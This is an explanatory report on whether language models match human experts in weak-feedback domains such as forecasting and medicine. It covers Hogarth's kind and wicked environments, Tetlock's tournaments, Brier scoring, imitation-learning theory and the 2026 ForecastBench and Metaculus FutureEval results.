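# How language models compare with human experts where feedback is weak: forecasting, medicine, negotiation, Diplomacy and social judgment

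## Wicked domains, imitation training and how judgment is scored

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn mainly by predicting text that people wrote. Researchers have compared them with human experts at forecasting world events, diagnosing and treating patients, negotiating, playing the strategy game Diplomacy and reading social situations. In these fields, feedback on bad judgments is late, rare or misleading, so long experience doesn't necessarily produce skill, and it can be hard to tell who judged well, even afterwards. Researchers disagree about whether a model that does well in these fields has acquired judgment or only learned to talk like an expert.

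### Kind and wicked environments

The terms "kind" and "wicked" learning environments come from the psychologist Robin Hogarth. As Hogarth (2002) explained in *Deciding analytically or trusting your intuition?*, people in a kind environment receive accurate and timely feedback. In a wicked one, the feedback is missing or misleading, and people can become confident in responses that are quite wrong. Chess is kind because a bad move loses material within minutes and the rules never change. Hogarth's stock example of a wicked environment is an early twentieth-century New York physician known for spotting typhoid before anyone else could. He felt each patient's tongue, did not wash his hands, and then predicted the disease, and his predictions always came true because he was spreading it.

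Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015), in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, made the idea more exact by separating the setting where a person learns from the setting where the person applies the lesson. An environment is kind when the two match, apart from random noise. In their example, a manager who hires on a test score sees how the successful applicants perform but never sees how the rejected ones would have done. If the new hires also get the best mentors, the test seems to predict performance better than it does, and another ten years of hiring will not reveal the error. With enough noise, predictions in a kind environment can still be less accurate than in some wicked ones.

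Daniel Kahneman, known for documenting flawed intuition, and Gary Klein, known for studying firefighters whose intuition worked, set out to write up their disagreement and found that they mostly agreed. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they concluded that an expert's intuition deserves trust only if the environment is regular enough to offer valid cues and the expert has had a chance to learn them through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Fire commanders meet both conditions, since a building about to collapse probably gives some sign of it and a commander sees many fires. Stock pickers fail the first because any public information that predicted a share's price would already be in the price. Experts' confidence does not show whether their intuition is trustworthy, since it depends on how consistent the evidence is rather than how good it is.

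Whole professions do not fit neatly into either category. Auditors can be skilled with accounts receivable and poor at spotting fraud, and Kahneman and Klein think such "fractionated expertise" is the rule. They class medicine as fairly regular on the whole, but feedback varies between its tasks. A doctor who reads a scan can learn whether the reading was right if a surgeon then operates, while a doctor who chooses one treatment over another never sees what the other would have done. A wicked domain is therefore a field in which feedback on the judgments at issue is delayed, missing, noisy or misleading, regardless of the feedback elsewhere in the profession.

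### How well human experts do

The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran forecasting tournaments for political experts from 1984 to 2003. In *Defining and Assessing Good Judgment*, he counts 284 participants, including officials, professors and journalists, and 28,000 predictions. Collins explains in *Expert Political Judgment* that experts typically spread ten points across three outcomes, such as economic growth below 1.75 per cent, between 1.75 and 3.25 per cent, or above 3.25 per cent. Their forecasts were often only slightly better than chance and usually worse than simple extrapolation. Experts with the biggest media profiles tended to do worse than less well-known colleagues. Tetlock also found that "hedgehogs", who see the world through one big theory, did worse than "foxes", who draw on many ideas, especially on long-term forecasts within the hedgehogs' own specialty.

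Later accounts overstated this result. Kahneman and Klein took it to show that experts were no better than untrained newspaper readers at long-range forecasting, and called the task "simply impossible". Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, still says the specialists barely beat dart-throwing chimps. Tetlock disputes that comparison. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues write that his experts struggled to beat people from other fields, but that the data never showed them to be level with random guessing and did not directly test horizons beyond five years. The same paper scores some questions left over from 1988 and 1997 that came due in 2022. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would get nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would move.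 The samples were small and the forecasters rushed, so this is only weak evidence against the claim that the task is impossible.

Clinicians have a similar record. Kahneman and Klein cite a meta-analysis of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, that compared human judges with mechanical formulas. The formulas did better in 63 studies, the humans did better in 8, and the other 65 showed no difference. Much of the formulas' advantage comes from weighing weak cues the same way every time, which people don't do.

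People can improve at forecasting when someone scores their forecasts. Between 2011 and 2015 Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the Good Judgment Project, which won a tournament run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. Simple training exercises raised accuracy, and an elite group, the superforecasters, stayed accurate across years and types of question. Forecasters had to commit to a number, and most questions came due within a year, so the feedback was about as quick and clear as world politics allows.

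The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament compared superforecasters with domain experts, 169 people in all. Outcomes are now known for 38 of its 172 questions, on subjects such as AI benchmarks, renewable energy and nuclear weapons. *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, from the tournament's organisers at the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that the two groups performed about equally. The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that was not statistically significant. Educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat simple rules that predict no change or extend the current trend, partly because many questions concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of many forecasts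 raised accuracy by roughly one standard deviation.

"Expert level" in a wicked domain can mean several different standards. A model might outperform the typical specialist and still do worse than the median judgment of thirty specialists, or than a straight-line extrapolation of last year's trend.

### How a language model learns

Developers first train a neural network to predict the next fragment of text in a very large body of writing, repeatedly adjusting the network's internal weights to reduce its errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, calls this stage pre-training and its product a base model. This is imitation training in the strict sense. The network does well by predicting what somebody wrote, whether or not the writer was right, so a column that confidently predicted the wrong election winner is as good a target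 as one that predicted the right one. An imitator might still do better than the people it copies, for instance if their separate errors cancel out.

Developers then refine the base model. They may train it further on selected examples from one field. They also have people compare outputs, and they reward the model for producing the kind people prefer. For Claude Opus 5, a model from 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5 system card* lists paid workers who choose between outputs. It also lists text generated by other models among the training data, so the model doesn't imitate only humans. Ratings are limited by what the raters can judge. Someone reading a prognosis can tell whether it sounds careful but can't know whether the patient lived. In a wicked domain, this stage could therefore reward a model for sounding like an expert as readily as for having expertise.

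The last part of training is reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, mainly mathematics and code. The model tries a problem, often writing out many intermediate steps, and earns a reward if its answer is correct. According to *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, an article in Transformer by the leaders of the safety report, all major general-purpose models now go through reinforcement learning to improve their reasoning. They have improved most where answers are easy to verify.

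Current models are therefore not pure imitators, which complicates every comparison with experts. A good forecast from a 2026 model might owe something to the forecasters' writing in its training data, to reasoning habits carried over from mathematics, or to a scaffold, the software that makes a model search, split up the question, run several times and combine the answers. Developers disclose little about training, so outsiders can seldom tell how much each contributed. The checkable rewards used in training come mostly from kind domains, because nobody can grade negotiations or ten-year prognoses in bulk the way a computer grades sums.

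### Scoring a judgment

Researchers usually grade forecasts with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 0.8 scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0 − 0.8)² = 0.64 if it does not. Researchers average the scores over many questions. Lower is better, and answering 0.5 to every question gives an average of 0.25.

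Because the score squares the error, forecasters get their best (lowest) expected score by reporting the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes an event has an 80 per cent chance, forecasting 0.8 gives an expected score of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16, while forecasting 1.0 gives 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.20. In general, if the true chance is *p* and the forecast is *q*, the expected score *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² is lowest when *q* = *p*.

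Scores from different studies are rarely comparable. The Good Judgment Project's tournament used the original Brier score, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. That version adds the errors for "yes" and "no", which doubles the score on a two-way question. Differences in question difficulty matter more. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters gave a 2.3 per cent chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did. On that question alone, their forecast gives a Brier score of about 0.95. A fair comparison requires forecasts on the same questions at the same time, and these are often missing. Harford reports that the best specialised AI forecasters scored 68.8 on one public index and the typical superforecaster 68.9, but the humans had answered a different set of questions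 two years earlier.

A Brier score also combines calibration and discrimination. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur, so a fifth of the events a forecaster puts at 20 per cent should happen. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to the cases that turn out positive than to those that do not. Suppose 20 of 100 patients will fall ill. One doctor gives every patient a 20 per cent risk, which is perfectly calibrated but does not distinguish the patients who will fall ill from the rest. A second doctor gives 60 per cent to the 20 who will fall ill and 40 per cent to the other 80, which separates the two groups perfectly but is badly calibrated. Both doctors have a Brier score of 0.16.

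Studies often report discrimination as AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive case received a higher probability than a randomly chosen negative one. The first doctor's AUC is 0.5, no better than chance, and the second's is 1. The second doctor is far more useful for deciding whom to examine first, but a patient weighing a risky operation needs accurate probabilities.

Some tasks have no outcome to score against, or the outcome was not recorded. Researchers then use expert-agreement scoring instead, which marks an answer right if a panel of experts chose it. A model that imitates the experts perfectly gets full marks, even when it repeats errors they share.

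### Three readings of the results

The models' successes may reflect transferable judgment, which is skill that holds up on new cases, changed wording and unfamiliar types of question. They may instead reflect fluent imitation, which sounds like an expert but lacks an expert's accuracy. Or the models may have real skill at some tasks and imitate experts at others. Harford observes that experts and language models are both good at plausible self-justification, so a persuasive explanation cannot distinguish skill from imitation.

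| Reading | New cases | Altered wording | Tasks scored by outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transferable judgment | Accuracy holds on events later than the training data | Answers change only when the relevant facts change | Accuracy matches the expert-sounding reasoning, and probabilities are calibrated |
| Fluent imitation | Accuracy drops where no similar expert text exists | Answers follow familiar phrases and surface cues | Results fall well below those on expert-agreement tests |
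| Uneven mixture | Accuracy holds for some types of question and drops for others | Some skills survive rewording and others break | Results vary by task, even within one profession |

All of these tests have flaws. A case that looks new can still suffer from leakage, where the answer reaches the model through its training data or a search result. Rewording a question affects people's answers too. Kahneman and Klein describe the anchoring effect, in which people who are first asked whether the average German car costs more or less than $100,000 later give far higher estimates than people whose first question used $30,000. A model whose answers change with the wording has a fault, but experts would need to take the same altered test before one could attribute that fault to imitation. And where the future is close to unpredictable, matching the experts on outcomes means little, because hardly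 any skill was possible.

Language models' skill in these fields is probably uneven. Kahneman and Klein found the same in human professionals, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the abilities of current systems as "jagged". But almost any set of results fits this view after the fact, so it isn't worth much unless we can use it to predict where models will do badly. Models may be strongest on problems that resemble mathematics or code, where answers can be checked during training. They may also do worse where less of the expertise has been written down. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses in neonatal intensive care who could recognise a life-threatening infection before blood tests came back positive, but who at first could not explain how. When researchers drew out the cues the nurses used, some had never appeared in the nursing or medical literature, so a model could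 not have learned them there.

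## Why an imitator could surpass the experts it learned from, or fall short of them

By 1970, psychologists had noticed that a short formula that crudely imitated an expert could predict better than the expert. The explanation also applies to neural networks, and it has the same main weakness there.

### Formulas that beat the clinicians they copy

Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, reanalysed ratings by 29 clinical psychologists. Each had rated 861 psychiatric patients from least to most psychotic, using 11 scores per patient from a personality questionnaire, the MMPI. For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a weighted sum of the 11 scores to match that psychologist's ratings as closely as possible, without using the patients' recorded diagnoses. Yet 86 per cent of these formulas agreed with the diagnoses better than the psychologists they copied did. The advantage was small,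 with an average correlation with the diagnosis of 0.31 for the formulas and 0.28 for the psychologists, but it held on new patients. Formulas fitted to a seventh of the cases beat their psychologists on the remaining cases 79 per cent of the time.

Researchers call this judgmental bootstrapping. Like other formulas, the copies gain by weighing the cues the same way every time, and Goldberg's equations show what inconsistency costs the psychologists. If accuracy means correlation with the diagnosis, then

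accuracy of the formula = *G* × *R*ₑ

accuracy of the psychologist = *G* × *R*ₑ × *R*ₛ + a term for nonlinear insight

Here *R*ₑ is the accuracy of the best possible linear formula, 0.46 in this study. *G* is the correlation between that formula's predictions and those of the psychologist's formula, on average 0.68. Multiplying the two gives the accuracy of the psychologist's formula, 0.31. *R*ₛ is the correlation between the psychologist's ratings and the formula fitted to them, on average 0.77, and multiplying by it lowers 0.31 to 0.24. Spotting patterns that a weighted sum misses then adds a little under 0.05 to the psychologist's accuracy. So the psychologists did find some of these patterns, but the benefit was smaller than the accuracy they lost through inconsistency and bad hunches.

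It is less clear how much of the expert's knowledge the formula captures. Dawes (1972), in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, reported that even linear models with random weights beat real judges, provided that someone had coded each cue in the right direction. On that evidence, the expert may contribute mainly by knowing which cues matter and in which direction, while the exact weights matter little.

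Goldberg also averaged the ratings of all 29 psychologists. The average correlated with the diagnoses at 0.35, better than the typical formula, and a formula fitted to the average did slightly worse, at 0.33. Averaging had already removed most of the inconsistency, so a formula had little left to remove.

### Learning from many imperfect players

A language model learns from many people, so it could in principle get the benefit of averaging their judgments without anyone deliberately combining them. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) worked out when this happens. They say a model "transcends" its sources if it scores higher on a task than the best of the experts who produced its training data.

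A model that imitates a group of experts perfectly can't outscore the best of them on average. It gives each answer as often as they did, so its expected score is the average of theirs. To beat the best expert, it has to choose the most common answers more often than the experts did. Users can make it do so by lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the model favours its most probable output. At a temperature of 1 the model reproduces the probabilities it learned, and near 0 it almost always gives the most likely answer, which amounts to a majority vote among the experts.

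Zhang and colleagues prove that low temperature produces transcendence exactly when the majority answer scores better overall than the best single expert. This can happen when the experts agree on right answers but differ in their wrong ones. It can also happen with a single expert who usually knows the best answer but sometimes picks at random, which is close to Goldberg's case. The proofs assume unlimited data, experts who all answer the same range of questions, and test questions from within that range.

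To test the theory, Zhang and colleagues trained small language models on the written move lists of online chess games, without the rules or a view of the board. Each model saw only games between players rated below a set ceiling. At a temperature of 0.001, which makes a model almost always play the move it rates most probable, the models with ceilings of 1000 and 1300 both played at a level of around 1500. Much of the gain came from a small number of positions. Weak players usually choose reasonable moves but blunder at critical points. They blunder in different ways, so their most common choice tends to be a better move.

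The model with a ceiling of 1500 did not surpass the players it learned from. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random slips, but that a 1500-rated player does not resemble a 2000-rated player in this way. They found that moves varied less in the games with higher ceilings, as this explanation requires. The explanation is plausible but not established, because they could measure this variation only in positions that many games share, mostly openings and endgames, and had only three sets of games to compare. They also caution that if a model removes errors from human play, that is not evidence that it can find solutions beyond a human expert.

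### When the experts share a mistake

Suppose experts answer a set of two-option questions. On 80 per cent of the questions, 70 per cent of the experts are right. The other 20 per cent involve a common misconception, and only 30 per cent of the experts get them right.

| Questions | Average expert | Imitator that samples its answers | Imitator that gives the commonest answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shared misconception (80% of the set) | 70% | 70% | 100% |
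| Shared misconception (20% of the set) | 30% | 30% | 0% |
| Whole set | 62% | 62% | 80% |

The majority-voting imitator beats the average expert by 18 points overall but is wrong on every question where most experts hold the misconception. Its confidence is no lower on those questions, because 70 per cent of the experts choose the majority answer every time, whether it is right or wrong. If the imitator reported that share as its probability of being right, it would state 70 per cent each time and be right 80 per cent of the time, so it would look slightly too cautious in a check of its overall calibration.

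Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser warned in 1965 that if judges share a misconception about some piece of information, a formula that simulates them will weight it wrongly too. Goldberg quotes the passage.

In wicked domains, experts probably make both errors that vary from person to person and errors that they share. Where feedback is missing or noisy, experts may go wrong in different directions, and a vote can cancel much of that error. Misleading feedback is worse for an imitator because experts can all learn the same false lesson from it. If a thousand managers have learned to trust a hiring test too much, a model trained on their reasoning will give the test too much weight as well.

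Combining several models does not necessarily help, because they make many of the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 per cent, below the best single model's 90.5, although at least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4 per cent of the questions. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) shows more generally that, in a simple statistical model of voting with positively correlated errors, some error remains however large the committee grows.

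A model could still avoid a common misconception if the people who know better write more about the subject. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, call this "skill selection" and distinguish it from the "skill denoising" of a majority vote. They invented a world of fictional people and places, gave simulated experts a mix of true and false beliefs about it, and trained a small language model on the experts' writing. With 100 experts who each knew 20 per cent of the facts and made independent errors, the model got over 80 per cent right. When the experts specialised and wrote mainly about their specialties, the model was almost perfectly accurate, even though each expert knew only 1 or 10 per cent of the facts.

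Selection depends on who writes the text the model learns from. In the two-expert case, Abreu and colleagues prove that the model can surpass both experts only if each tends to supply more of the text on the questions they answer better. Lawyers probably write most of the text about contract law. In political forecasting, the weaker forecasters may write more, since the most prominent experts Tetlock studied tended to do worse.

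The same experiments tested whether a model could answer questions that none of its experts could, by combining facts known to different experts. The model answered 34 per cent correctly, and over 60 per cent when it wrote out the intermediate step. A method that exploits simple word associations scored 20 per cent. The experiments used an artificial world and errors designed by the researchers, so they show that a model can surpass its sources in these ways, but not how often real text meets the conditions.

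### Outcomes recorded in text

Training text contains experts' answers, but it also records what happened afterwards. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, points out that the internet contains both the results sections of scientific papers and news stories about events that perhaps nobody could have foreseen. When a network learns to predict such text, the reported outcomes correct its errors. If the training data include ten years of election columns and the election results, the network has the material to learn how often the columnists were wrong, and about what.

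Yudkowsky adds that predicting a mistake differs from making one. An actress can play someone well enough to guess which errors that person will make without being prone to those errors herself. So there is no reason for the training task to stop rewarding improvement once a model reaches the level of the people who wrote the text.

Most commenters on the post accepted that the task does not limit a model to human ability, but they disputed how much follows from that. One objected that an ideal predictor's behavior reveals very little about how a network of realistic size, trained on a realistic amount of text, will behave. Another noted that existing models made mistakes that none of their human sources would make. Training also rewards a model for predicting both the columns and the election results, so a prompt that resembles the opening of a column may well produce a columnist's forecast,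 even if the model has learned enough to make a better one.

The written record also has the gaps that make a domain wicked. A patient's notes can't include the result of a treatment the doctor didn't choose. Randomised trials fill part of this gap by comparing groups of patients, but no such trial exists for most choices in diplomacy or business. The record is better in forecasting, because most tournament questions eventually get a published answer. Developers can even train models directly on forecasts whose outcomes are now known. This second route to exceeding experts should therefore work best where outcomes are late but public, and worst where the record never includes the result of the alternative.

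### Why a copy can play worse than the original

Behavioral cloning is imitation training on recorded actions, such as moves in human games. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025), a survey of the field, describes the aim as replicating the expert's behavior and says an imitator is not generally expected to outperform the expert.

Whether a chess network outplays the people it imitates depends on how good those people are. Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues trained nine networks on online games, one for each rating level from 1100 to 1900 (*Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*). They report that each version plays above the level it learned from, and they compare the weakest to a committee of 1100-rated players, which averages out individual slips but still makes many human blunders. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) agree about the weak versions but not the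 strong ones (*Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*). Based on the networks' ratings in online play, they put the strongest version hundreds of points below the 1900-rated players it imitates, except in bullet chess, where players have very little time to think. They also report that Go programs that only imitated top-level games never got past the middle of the expert range on public servers.

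Jacob and colleagues tested an imitator trained on human games of Diplomacy in a pool of eight programs, using the version of the game without messages. It scored 7.9 per cent, where equal skill would give 14.3 per cent, and two programs that added planning to imitation scored over 31 per cent. The experiment shows that an imitator can play much better with planning added, but it does not measure how far the imitator falls short of the people it copied, because no humans took part.

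The bullet chess exception suggests one reason an imitator might fall short. Strong players calculate several moves ahead, but the record of a game shows only the moves they chose. A network that has to choose a move without looking ahead can copy the result of a calculation in familiar positions, but it can't redo the calculation in a new one. Jacob and colleagues found evidence for this when they let the chess networks look ahead. The share of moves predicted correctly rose from 53.2 to 54.3 per cent for 1900-rated players, but only from 51.1 to 51.3 per cent for 1100-rated players. Goldberg's psychologists, by contrast, had no need to look ahead, because they weighed 11 numbers once and faced no opponent.

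The other cause is that small errors build on one another. *Physical AI* (2026) explains that cloning covers the situations in the demonstrations but not those that the copy's own mistakes create. A strong player's games contain few positions that follow a beginner's blunder, so a copy that makes one has little guidance about what to do next. It is then more likely to err again and move further from its data.

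Suppose an imitator errs on 1 per cent of moves while it is in familiar positions, and after its first error every later move is bad. On average, it will play about 2 bad moves in a 20-move game and about 7 in a 40-move game. If it could recover immediately from each error, the averages would be 0.2 and 0.4. Theorists of imitation learning have known since 2010 that, in the worst case, the number of bad moves grows roughly with the square of the game's length while errors are rare.

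The worst case isn't inevitable. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, proved that with logarithmic loss, a common training objective, the number of demonstrations a copy needs does not have to grow with the length of the task. Their result requires that the total reward stays fixed, that the network can represent the expert's behaviour, and that the set of possible behaviours isn't too complex. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, copies did no worse on longer tasks. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) adds that compounding errors appear milder when actions come in discrete steps, as in board games and text, than in the continuous control of a robot. In high-level chess, the requirement that the network can represent the expert may fail, if a network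 that picks moves without calculating ahead can't represent a player who does.

Language models face a version of the same problem, since each word they write becomes part of the text they continue from. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post, drawing on an argument by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, gives the example of a chatbot that is analysing a chess game and wrongly writes that the queen has been captured. Chess books don't contain that mistake, so the model must then continue a text unlike any in its training data, and it goes on as if the queen were gone. Others replied that a model can reread its work and fix the error, as people do, though the first commenter had found that ChatGPT rarely did.

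That exchange concerned models from 2023. Reinforcement learning now lets a model practise on its own attempts, so it can learn to recover from mistakes that no human author would have made, at least in mathematics and code. In forecasting, a model can check its reasoning before it commits to a single probability, but in a negotiation, by the time it notices a mistake, the other side has already read it and may be acting on it.

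## Forecasting tournaments on events that had not yet happened

The answer to a question about next month can't be in a model's training data or turn up in a search. For this reason Epoch AI, a research group that follows AI progress, sees no risk of contaminated training data in a benchmark that uses only unresolved events.

Several earlier claims that AI had caught up with human forecasters came from backtests, in which researchers ask a model about past events and try to hide everything written since. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review from the forecasting website Metaculus, describes the problems with one such test. On 177 old Metaculus questions, the system's raw Brier score was 0.0999, worse than the human crowd's 0.0952. Its score improved to 0.0934 after Platt scaling, which adjusts a forecaster's probabilities to improve their calibration, but the crowd's forecasts did not get the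 same correction. The system may also have seen some of the answers, because search engines misdate web pages and articles from after the event can get past a date filter. An informal test on other questions did not reproduce the result.

Prospective tournaments remove that kind of leak, but researchers have to wait for the events to happen. The tournaments can still be misleading if the human opponents weren't at their best or the questions needed little judgment, and most of the argument over the 2026 results is about those two possibilities.

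### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute, whose president is Philip Tetlock, runs ForecastBench, a continuous tournament for AI systems. It has two kinds of question. A program generates dataset questions by filling in templates from public data series, such as economic statistics, share prices and records of armed conflict. Market questions come from websites where people bet on or forecast events, including Polymarket and Metaculus. Entrants to the main leaderboard may use any scaffold they like.

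The human standard is the median forecast of a group of superforecasters who answered one set of questions in 2024. AI systems now answer different questions, which may be easier or harder, so the institute adjusts the Brier scores for difficulty. Such adjustments compare forecasters through others who answered questions from both sets. Suppose the superforecasters beat an old model by 0.03 on the 2024 questions, and a new system beats the same old model by 0.03 on this year's. The new system and the superforecasters are then rated equal, although they never answered the same question. This works if the old model is equally skilled on both sets, and each further step in a chain of comparisons adds error.

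Human experts forecast more accurately than the best language models in the paper that introduced the benchmark. The institute's late 2025 update, *How well can large language models predict the future*, reported a gap of about 0.02 in difficulty-adjusted Brier score between superforecasters and the best model.

In March 2026 the institute began to report results on the Brier Index, which equals 100 × (1 − √Brier score). Perfect foresight scores 100, and answering 50 per cent every time scores 50. Superforecasters were then still ahead on both kinds of question, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*. On market questions they led the nearest AI by 80.3 to 75.8, which corresponds to Brier scores of about 0.039 and 0.059. Good Judgment sells forecasts by superforecasters, so it has a commercial interest in the results of these contests.

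AI systems closed the gap within months, matching the superforecasters on dataset questions in May. In July the blogger Scott Alexander published *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* on Astral Codex Ten, and the Forecasting Research Institute responded with *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The top system, from a company called Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, gathers forecasts from several models and has another model analyse their reasoning before it produces a final forecast. It was the first named system to rank above the superforecaster median on market questions.

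The superforecasters kept a slight lead across all questions, and the institute tested whether luck could explain it. For Cassi, the one-sided p-value was 0.41. This means that if Cassi and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance in the selection of questions would produce a lead at least this large about 41 per cent of the time. The p-values were 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from xAI and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. All are well above the usual threshold of 0.05. But a p-value of 0.41 doesn't mean there is a 41 per cent chance that the two are equal, and a test on too few questions can give a high p-value even when a real gap exists. The institute says the results fit parity better than an AI lead.

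In Harford's autumn figures, the typical superforecaster scored 68.9 on the Brier Index and the best AI scored 68.8, a difference of less than 0.001 in Brier score. Ordinary people averaged 62.8, and language models without special tuning scored a little over 61. Harford points out that all of these forecasters are much nearer to guessing than to perfection, since someone who gave 68.9 per cent to every outcome that then occurred would also score 68.9. Still, superforecasters beat the public by six points, so doing well on these questions does take some kind of skill, and the specialised systems have as much of it as the superforecasters had.

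Few people expected this so soon. In a survey the institute published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the ForecastBench mark by 2028, the median expert by 2030, and the median member of the public by 2033.

### Disputes over the baseline, the entries and the questions

Good Judgment objected to the July announcement in *Not So Fast*. Its main complaint is that the comparison uses human forecasts from July 2024, while the AI systems improve every month. The people who made those forecasts worked largely alone and hardly updated them, whereas superforecasters normally argue with one another and revise as news comes in. Good Judgment cites the Good Judgment Project's randomised experiments, in which teams consistently did better than individuals.

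The institute acknowledges part of this, noting that it last collected superforecasts in 2024 and that the extrapolation from them becomes less reliable with time. It promised a new superforecaster round for fall 2026, and Harford wrote in October that the forecasts were still coming in. Alexander, who had recently talked to people at the institute, still relied on the July comparison in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* on 19 November. As of early December 2026, no results from the new round appear to be public.

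The baseline may be too strong in another respect. A reader of the institute's 2025 update objected that it was unfair to compare one model with the median of a crowd of superforecasters, because the median benefits from pooling. That objection applies less to Cassi's system, which pools several models.

One respondent to the February survey remarked that, with enough evaluations, some system would pass the mark by luck (Good Judgment, *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*). *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) counted 527 forecasters tested by 11 August. Suppose 20 systems are somewhat worse than the superforecasters, so that each has a 5 per cent chance of scoring above them. If their results are independent, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent.

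In practice the systems answer many of the same questions and often agree, so extra entries raise the chance of a lucky winner by less than this suggests. One lucky winner also can't explain the results on dataset questions, where 17 submissions ranked above the superforecasters on the institute's preliminary leaderboard in July. That leaderboard ranks a system once at least 225 of its dataset questions have resolved, usually about ten days after it enters. The 17 results aren't independent, though, because three came from one company, Torchcast, and all 17 depend on the same adjustment for difficulty. If the adjustment makes the superforecasters look slightly worse than they were, every entry benefits.

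Good Judgment also criticises the questions. Dataset questions favour a machine that can look up a long data series and work out how often something has happened before. The institute agrees that models may have an advantage there, and regards market questions as the better test because many concern one-off events with no such series. But Good Judgment pointed out that the institute's examples of market questions included whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. A sports database and a climate record can help a forecaster a lot with both. A system can also do well on market questions by copying the market price. And in the first half of 2026, most of the questions that had resolved were about the near future, while the longer-range ones were still open.

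These are good reasons to distrust a small lead in either direction. They give less reason to think the superforecasters are still far ahead, because the baseline was equally frozen in March and July, and in March the superforecasters led comfortably.

### Ten professionals against ten bots

Metaculus runs a series of contests, now called FutureEval, that avoids several of these problems by recruiting people separately for each comparison. It picks ten professional forecasters, called Pros, based on their record on the site. In the spring 2026 round, they answered 99 questions. They had three days for each question and could see and comment on one another's forecasts. The bots saw each question only in the last hour and a half of those three days and could not see the Pros' forecasts. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* gives typical questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver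 in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing before 15 March.

Metaculus also deals with the problem that, when many bots compete, some will score well by luck. In spring, 173 bots competed, 65 of them Metaculus's own. Metaculus ranked them on the questions the Pros did not answer and chose the top ten as a team, so any luck that helped a bot get chosen would not carry over to the 99 questions used to compare the team with the Pros. Each side's forecast on a yes-or-no question is the median of its members' forecasts.

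For a question that resolves "yes", the head-to-head score is

100 × ln(bot team's probability ÷ Pro team's probability)

so zero means the two gave the same probability, and a negative score means the bots gave less to what actually happened. If the Pros said 60 per cent and the bots 49, the bots score about −20. The last column of the table converts each round's average in this way. It is a guide to size only, as some questions ask for a quantity or offer several options.

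| Round | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval | Equivalent bot forecast when the Pros give the true outcome 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 53.6% |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | 54.9% |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 50.3% |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 | 49.1% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 | 59.3% |
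| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 (worked out from the p-value) | 59.8% |

The first four rounds had no clear trend, and their intervals are so wide that the bots' true level could have been around −15 throughout. The intervals for mid-2025 and spring 2026 are far apart, so the bots almost certainly improved between those rounds. The interval also shrank from 17 points wide to 7 on a similar number of questions, so the gap between the bots and the Pros varied less from question to question, as well as being smaller on average.

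*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, covers the latest round. The Pros won again, by 0.26 points a question, but that margin is well within chance (two-sided p = 0.935). The change since spring is too (p = 0.784), so the last two rows are not evidence of a continuing climb.

"Not statistically distinguishable" is a weaker claim than "equal", and Metaculus says its spring result was not a tie. The spring interval is consistent with a Pro lead of nearly five points. The summer result looks closer, but its interval is wider, so it rules out less. To show that the teams are equal for practical purposes, Metaculus would need an interval that fits within a small margin, such as one point either side of zero. With scores as variable as they were in spring, that would take about 1,300 questions instead of 99.

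In the spring data, the Pros did better than the bots on 64 per cent of the questions. If each side had been equally likely to win any given question, a split that uneven would occur in about one round in a hundred, which suggests that the teams were not alike. The averages were close only because many of the bots' wins were by larger margins, and a few such wins can change an average over 99 questions a lot.

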